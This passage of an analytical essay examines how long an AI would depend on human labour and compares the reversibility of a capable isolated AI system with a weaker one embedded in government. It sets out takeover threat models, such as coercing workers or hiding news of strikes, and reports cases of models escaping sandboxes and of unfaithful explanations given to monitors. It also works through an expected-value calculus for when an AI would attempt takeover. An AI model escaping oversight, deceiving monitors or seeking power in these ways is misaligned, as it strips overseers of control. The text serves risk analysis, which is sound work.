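If factories made 50,000 humanoids in 2026, as Counterpoint projects, and doubled production every year, they would have made about 100 million by the end of 2036. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with human abilities to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. He accepts that costs fall predictably once mass production begins, so the disagreement is largely about whether today's robots are good enough to count as the start of that trend.

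Most of these robots aren't doing the work that an AI would need. Counterpoint found that more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research or the production of training data. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics, or about 4,000 robots combined. TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses made up over 70%, but "commercial" may include robots hired as performers and guides. AgiBot, the largest maker, expects to have about 1,000 robots at Chimelong's theme parks by the end of the year. IT Home describes use in factories and warehouses as still at the proof-of-concept stage.

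An earlier forecast in Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* put logistics, manufacturing and the car industry at 72% of installations in 2027. That would require a very rapid change, since The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026) reports that carmakers were running pilots with single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of humanoids in their plants.

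Ordinary industrial robots are far more common. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) counted a record five million in factories in 2025. Lee expects machines like these to take over 95% to 99% of the work in many jobs, while a person carries parts, clears jams and makes repairs. Factories would then be much more productive but would still need people.

Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The 2026 shipments are some evidence against him. But he also wanted to see robots that were cheap and easy to repair, and shipment figures don't show how long the robots last.

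### What chip makers know

Even a large supply of good robots might not be enough to run a chip factory. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving behind the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as the settings that stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

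Cotra gives two replies. AI companies badly need more chips, so they have a strong commercial reason to train AI on this work while the experts are still doing it. Future systems may also be much better at learning unfamiliar tasks from textbooks and experiments, so they could do a new job badly at first and then improve.

Experiments take time, though. If an AI had to run 40 tests one after another to find a fault, and each took three months, it would need ten years however fast it could think. It could finish sooner by running tests in parallel if it had enough machines. Lee admits he doesn't know enough about the industry to have a strong view, and neither he nor Cotra cites a measurement of how much of the work depends on unwritten knowledge.

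His thought experiment also removes all the experts at once. An AI that took control of a chip factory could instead keep them working for years and record what they did.

### The industrial explosion

If AI and robots could do all the physical work in an economy, they could build more robots and factories, which could build still more. The research organisation Forethought has studied this possibility, which it calls an "industrial explosion", since 2025. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases. AI first directs human workers, then autonomous machines build more of themselves, and finally factories make products with atomic precision. They discuss the case that the physical economy could double every week, and the limits that natural resources might impose.

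Binder's estimate is slower because he assumes no new technology apart from AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost. He used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017 and the equipment each held. From these he calculated the fastest the whole system could grow if machines did all the labour. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays.

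An automated economy could grow faster than today's mainly because it could reinvest more of its output. A hypothetical economy has machines worth £100 billion that produce £100 billion of goods a year. If people consume £80 billion and £17 billion replaces worn-out machines, only £3 billion is left for new ones, and the stock of machines grows by 3%. If people consumed nothing, it would grow by 83%. A human economy couldn't use so many new machines because it would run out of workers, but an automated one could manufacture the workers too.

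Growth would start slowly because there are few suitable robots and machine tools. Binder expects total economic output to take several years to double, and electricity generation to take about four. If one task in 20 could not be automated, he argues, workers from the other 19 could move to it, so output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short.

Even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely change his growth rate, which partly addresses Lee's worry about expense. It doesn't address Lee's point about tacit knowledge, because the tables list a chip factory's purchases but not its engineers' knowledge. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) examined nine counterarguments to very rapid growth and found most of them unlikely to be decisive, but concluded that high confidence wasn't warranted, partly because physical bottlenecks remain an open question.

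The growth rate of the robot population determines how long an AI would go on needing people. If robots could do 1% of the necessary physical work and their numbers doubled every year, they could do all of it in under seven years. If they doubled every week, it would take less than seven weeks.

### People with cameras and earpieces

An AI could also direct people to do physical work for it. Cotra suggests a weaker milestone, in which workers wear cameras and earpieces and the AI tells them what to do, so they need no special training. Luisa Rodriguez, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, describes something similar, with superintelligent systems coaching unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone.

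Lee agrees that this could happen sooner. He thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society through willing workers a decade or more before robots could replace them at a reasonable cost. But he and Cotra disagree about how many workers it would need. Cotra asked whether a few thousand people might be enough if millions of robots did most of the work. Lee first guessed tens of millions, then said he didn't know whether it was millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

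His reason is that the remaining jobs are scattered. If a mine in Chile has one task that its robots can't do, somebody has to be at that mine. Suppose the supply chain has 50,000 such sites and each needs one person on hand at all times. With 40-hour weeks, that takes 210,000 people, even if each of them does only a few minutes' work a day.

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and Lee didn't dispute this. Cotra would like researchers to map the whole supply chain and track the number as it falls, because an AI that needed only hundreds or thousands of people might find enough by coercing people or recruiting willing defectors.

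### Killing everyone and ruling everyone

An AI that killed every person before becoming self-sufficient would soon shut down as well. Cotra therefore treats self-sufficiency as a requirement for AI to cause human extinction. This holds only if the AI must survive to get what it wants and judges its situation correctly. An AI that didn't care about its own survival, or overestimated how long the power grid would run without people, could still kill everyone.

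Ruling people doesn't require self-sufficiency. Every human ruler has depended on other people for food and soldiers, and an AI could likewise get people to work for it by paying, persuading or threatening them. Cotra thinks AI systems might take over the world and keep firm control while relying on people for important physical tasks. The systems could then order people to build whatever they needed to become self-sufficient.

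Lee's median of fifty years is therefore relevant to how long an AI in control would have a practical reason to keep people alive, but it is not a forecast of when takeover becomes possible.

### Whether workers could use their leverage

If an AI needs tens of millions of workers, those workers might be able to refuse its orders. By Emerson's rule, their power over the AI would equal its dependence on them. Binder, like Kulveit and colleagues, thinks citizens have had similar power over governments that needed them.

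But the AI would depend on its workers as a group and hardly at all on any one of them. Suppose a worker considers joining a successful strike 1 point better than staying at work, and joining a failed one 9 points worse. She will join only if she thinks the strike has more than a 90% chance of succeeding. If ten million people make the same calculation and each doubts that enough others will join, nobody strikes, even if they all want the AI gone. An AI that controlled their phones could encourage those doubts by hiding news of other strikes.

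People have sometimes overcome this problem. In March 1920 a general strike helped defeat a military coup in Germany within days, but the strikers were already organised in unions, and members of the elected government had called on them to stop work. Enslaved people did most of the labour on Caribbean sugar plantations for generations, but they seldom gained their freedom through their owners' dependence on them.

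Some workers would have much more leverage than others. Electricity workers could stop the AI's computers within hours, but the blackout would also leave people without water and hospitals. A strike at a chip factory would do the public less immediate harm, but the AI could run on its existing chips for years. If Lee is right about tacit knowledge, though, the AI couldn't easily replace the factory's engineers. Workers who only follow instructions from an earpiece would be much easier to replace.

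The AI's need for workers might rise before it fell. Binder thinks the rush to build robots could at first draw more people into factories, so workers' leverage might be greatest while they were building their replacements. To use that leverage, they would also need to know they were working for a hostile AI, and they might not know this if it hired them through ordinary companies.

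## Which is harder to reverse, a capable isolated system or a weaker embedded one?

Workers could use their leverage only after an AI had taken control. It would be better to remove a dangerous system before then, but some systems would be much harder to remove than others. Two hypothetical systems illustrate the difference.

System A is far better than human experts at research, hacking and persuasion. It runs on one cluster of computers with no outside connection and exchanges text with six reviewers, who decide which of its answers may leave the building. It owns nothing, and nobody outside the company relies on it.

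System B plans about as well as a competent clerk. Over eight years, the government of a medium-sized country has installed it in fourteen ministries. It routes pension and salary payments, schedules freight through the ports, and drafts routine decisions, most of which officials sign unchanged. The ministries have closed the offices that used to do this work.

The real systems closest to A are unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who said the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which summarises the same reporting, the models surpass every released system in mathematics, science and AI research but are harder to control. Nothing quite like B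 exists, although Albania has an AI minister that holds such a job in title only.

### Comparing the two

| | A, capable but isolated | B, weaker but embedded |
|---|---|---|
| What must happen before serious harm | Somebody connects it, it finds a way out, or a reviewer acts on harmful advice | A fault or a bad instruction is enough |
| How fast harm could follow | Perhaps within hours of getting out | Minutes for payments, days for freight, years for biased decisions |
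| How visible the danger is | Hard to see, because it lies in what the system could do elsewhere | Its accounts are on record, but lost skills and habits of trust aren't |
| Cost of shutting it down today | Delayed research | Late pensions, blocked ports and a backlog of decisions |
| What remains afterwards | The knowledge of how to build it again | Ministries that can't do the work themselves |

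OpenAI has released some evidence about how much warning people might get if a system like A escaped. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack through an expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the monitor raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In September, it flagged a new escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

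A warning of 30 hours would leave plenty of time to turn off a cluster, but A would be a much better hacker than those agents. If it needed only ten minutes to copy itself to another company's servers, it would finish before anyone looked at the alert. The replay was also a fairly easy test, because OpenAI had already studied the attack.

A fault in B may cause harm immediately. If B sent a day's pensions to the wrong accounts, people would complain by the evening and the banks could return much of the money. A slight bias would be harder to catch. If B favoured one shipping company in 2% of its decisions, officials might not notice for years.

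A's owner could delete its weights in an afternoon, but that would only delay the danger, because the people who trained it would still know how they did it. Eth and Davidson estimate that software progress has the effect of doubling computing power every six months. If that continues, a training run that needs $1 billion of computing today would need about $63 million in two years, even if chips got no cheaper. Removing B would leave no dangerous knowledge behind, since many developers can build a system that does clerical work competently, but fourteen ministries would still need one. They would probably install another AI, as the Pentagon did when it removed Claude.

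### The case that A is worse

The capable system is harmless only as long as people keep it isolated. In the September escape, OpenAI had misconfigured DNS, the service that translates website names into network addresses, and a model in training used the mistake to reach the internet. If the chance of such a lapse is 1% a week, the chance of at least one in a year is 41%. At 0.1% a week, it is 5%. Copies on other people's machines may be impossible to remove, so one lapse could make the system permanent.

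A's owner may also end the isolation on purpose, because the system is worth more when more people can use it. Exame reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, with help from a research version of Claude. A company with such a model will want to offer it to other scientists, and then to drug companies and governments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that deployment decisions also reflect strategic pressure and the expectation that early adopters will gain a lasting advantage.

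A model is often isolated only at an early stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safeguards for each stage, from sandboxed research to internal use and then public release. According to Exame, people at the two companies are discussing whether to keep future models in the lab or stop training more advanced ones. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system in-house doesn't eliminate the risk.

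The reviewers are a weak point too, even if nobody connects A to a network. People outside will still use its answers, and some could be harmful in ways that only a better expert than the reviewers would notice. They could limit A to answers that a simple program can check, such as formal proofs. The communities behind Lean and Mathlib, which are used to check mathematics by computer, said they had verified Alpöge's proof this way. But most of what people would want from A, such as a drug design or a business plan, can't be checked like this.

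It is also harder to measure A's capability than to list what B's position allows it to do. An auditor could go through B's accounts and record what each one permits, but a test of A depends on what A discloses. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) reports claims that some advanced models omit details of their reasoning, or give explanations that satisfy the people monitoring them but don't reflect how the models reached their answers. These claims come from unnamed sources, but if they are right, a reassuring test result for A might mean very little.

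The auditor's list would also be incomplete, because it wouldn't show how many officials could still do B's work. The government could find that out by switching B off in one ministry for a day. There is no equally safe way to find out what A would do with an internet connection.

### The case that B is worse

Switching off a capable isolated system causes little disruption today. unwire.hk reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after an internal research model got past its network isolation, and resumed on 1 October. A pause like this mainly delays the developer's work, and this one shows that a developer may start again within two weeks.

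Removing B costs more every year, as clerks retire and new software comes to depend on it. The government may eventually decide that removal is no longer worth the cost, even if the danger hasn't changed. For example, suppose a disastrous failure of B would cost £100 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected loss over five years is £5 billion, so a government that plans five years ahead should remove B if doing so costs £3 billion today. But if the cost of removal rises by 25% a year, it will pass £5 billion in a little over two years, and by the same calculation it will then be cheaper to keep B.

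The ministries could slow this down by keeping some trained staff and practising without B. If that held the annual increase to 5%, the government would have more than ten years to decide. The example leaves out the money B saves. If those savings were included, the government would prefer to keep B even sooner.

But B's limited capability also limits how bad things can get. B couldn't plan a campaign to prevent its own removal, so a government willing to accept the disruption could replace it one ministry at a time. Stix and colleagues distinguish "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage but can be contained with difficulty, from "strict" loss of control, from which recovery is impossible, as with human extinction. B could cause the bounded kind by itself. It is hard to see how it could cause the strict kind, whereas A might if it escaped.

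The embedded system is harder to reverse today, but the isolated system could become harder to reverse after one mistake. Which is worse overall depends on how likely the isolated system is to escape before its owner shuts it down permanently. Running it for a month carries much less risk than running it for ten years.

### A's model in B's place

The supplier could replace B's model with A's in an overnight update. The resulting third system, C, would inherit B's whole position.

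C would combine the dangers of both. Like B, it could do harm within minutes, but it could also do so deliberately and hide the cause. Shutting it down would be as disruptive as shutting down B, and while ministers hesitated, C could copy itself elsewhere or delay the payments of anyone who tried to replace it. Nobody would have examined the combination, since researchers would have tested the model in isolation and auditors would have checked only whether B's permissions were suitable for a clerk.

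If B didn't exist, A's owner would have to persuade fourteen ministries separately to install A, which could take years. Once B is in place, a single supplier can replace it with A in all of them. A country that installs a harmless clerical system in every ministry has therefore already completed most of the steps needed to install a dangerous one. A could also reach the same position without anyone's permission, by escaping and breaking into B's accounts. So we can't assess the danger of either system without knowing whether the other exists.

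The government could reduce this risk by starting each new model with read-only access in one ministry and adding permissions as officials checked its work.

### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues call a situation like this a "state of vulnerability", in which a sufficiently capable AI has acquired, or could independently acquire, enough resources, access and permissions to cause a loss of control once something triggers it.

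The definition includes what an AI could acquire, so it can apply to A before A has acquired anything. The state of vulnerability has already begun if A could persuade a reviewer to connect it, but not if its isolation is secure. B already has a great deal of access, but the definition also requires enough capability. A clerk's ability might be enough for bounded loss of control, but it almost certainly isn't for the strict kind. C could meet the definition for both kinds.

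People can bring about this state by misjudging a system, accepting more risk for more usefulness, or trying to keep up with competitors. An AI can also bring it about by getting around the limits on its access. Stix and colleagues think society will probably get there one way or another. They expect capabilities, including those relevant to loss of control, to keep improving. They also expect the economic and strategic benefits of giving AI more access to grow until restricting that access becomes undesirable or too difficult.

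The events of 2026 only partly support the second prediction. OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra for more time to meet its safety criteria, then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Exame. Five days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for a limit on the most powerful systems until people have reliable ways to control them. So developers sometimes hold back, but we don't yet know whether they would if it meant giving up a product for years.

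Stix and colleagues then argue that a state of vulnerability will very probably end in loss of control, which could be triggered by misalignment or just a malfunction. In one of their examples of a malfunction, users asked GPT-3 about an odd string of letters and it explained the word "distribute" instead. Nobody can prove in advance that a system will never malfunction, and the risk changes whenever the system, its access or its use changes, so they conclude that every deployment is a gamble.

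But repeated changes make loss of control nearly certain only if the risk from each change doesn't fall fast enough. If each of 200 changes carries a 0.5% chance of loss of control, the total chance is about 63%. If people learn from each change and halve the risk of the next, the total stays below about 1%, however many changes they make. The argument therefore needs a reason to think that safeguards won't improve faster than the dangers grow. Stix and colleagues give some reasons to doubt that safeguards will keep up, such as competition and the possibility that future systems will get around them. They also say that, with enough layers of testing, monitoring and emergency planning, society might be able to indefinitely prevent the trigger from causing harm.

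The kind of trigger also matters. A malfunction in B could stop pension payments the same day, while one in A would usually produce a strange answer that a reviewer would throw away. Escaping and staying free takes a long series of sensible steps, which a malfunction is unlikely to produce, so the main worry for A is misalignment. Stix and colleagues' point that malfunctions would remain even if researchers solved alignment therefore applies mostly to embedded systems.

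### How an AI's options affect its incentives

Even a misaligned AI might not attempt a takeover if it had something better to do. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares an AI's best "rogue" option, meaning its best way to seek power that people didn't intend it to have, with its best alternative. For a takeover attempt, the choice depends on five things:

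- p, the AI's estimate of its chance of success.
- S, how much it would value the world after a successful takeover.
- I, how much it would dislike what it had to do along the way, such as lying or killing.
- F, how bad it would consider a failed attempt.
- N, how much it values the best option that doesn't involve a takeover.

Carlsmith doesn't give a formula, but he assumes that the AI reasons roughly in terms of expected value. It would then attempt a takeover if

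p(S − I) − (1 − p)F > N,

which means that p must be greater than (N + F)/(S − I + F). For example, if S is 100, I is 20, F is 40 and N is 50, the AI needs a 75% chance of success. If its inhibitions were three times as strong, it wouldn't try even if success were certain, because S − I would be only 40.

Suppose A has these values and estimates that a takeover attempt from inside the cluster would have a 10% chance of success. It will cooperate. If the supplier then installs the same model in the ministries and the chance rises to 80%, it will make the attempt, even though its goals have not changed. Good behaviour in isolation is therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave as C. B's chance of success would be close to zero, and it would probably never consider a takeover.

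Isolation can also make an attempt more attractive. If A expects only to answer six people's questions until somebody deletes it, it may put little value on cooperating and have little to lose by failing. If N and F are both 5, the chance of success it needs to justify an attempt falls from 75% to 12%, barely more than the 10% it has. Carlsmith suggests trying to make an AI's alternatives more satisfying, which would raise the required chance.

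In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith says he thinks the classic argument for AI takeover depends heavily on takeover being easy. In Bostrom's example, an AI that has to make a single paperclip takes over the world so that it can check and recheck that the paperclip exists. If the AI is already 99.9% sure that it does, taking over can make it at most 0.1 percentage points more certain. Carlsmith points out that even a 1% chance of the takeover ending with the paperclip destroyed would make the plan much less appealing.

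C also has more routes than A. A can get out only through a flaw in the cluster or through its reviewers, so training it not to deceive people might block one of its few routes. C could use payments, freight, drafted decisions or any of thousands of officials who trust it, so it would be more likely to find a route that its training didn't block.

In the discussion of *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith quotes an example from his 2021 report about hiring a contractor called Bob. Bob doesn't have to share his employer's goals. The employer pays him, doesn't let him use the company's bank account, and relies on the law to discourage theft. But if Bob were a better hacker, he might get into the account anyway. The capable isolated system is like a brilliant hacker without access to the account, and the weaker embedded one is like an ordinary contractor who has had access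 for years.

This account weakens the argument that a state of vulnerability will almost inevitably lead to disaster. A misaligned AI might be able to cause a loss of control but judge the attempt not worth the risk, so misalignment alone isn't always enough to trigger one. Carlsmith still worries about a similar state, which he calls a global vulnerability condition, where people stay in power only because they succeed in restricting what AI systems can do or because the systems choose not to seek power. He thinks we are probably heading for it even if no single AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, since several systems could seek power together or separately.

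He also distinguishes between trying to block every dangerous option an AI might have and accepting that it has some but hoping it won't use them. A's owner is still trying to block every such option, while a government that installed C would be relying largely on C's goodwill.

One reader of Carlsmith's essay replied that an AI could often do better by getting rich lawfully, since wars are costly and risky and other AI systems might fight back. Another reader expected a misaligned AI to see almost no value in the peaceful alternatives. They disagree about N, which nobody has measured. The first reader conceded that his argument doesn't address a peaceful takeover in which people voluntarily hand control to AI over time, which is how B got its position.
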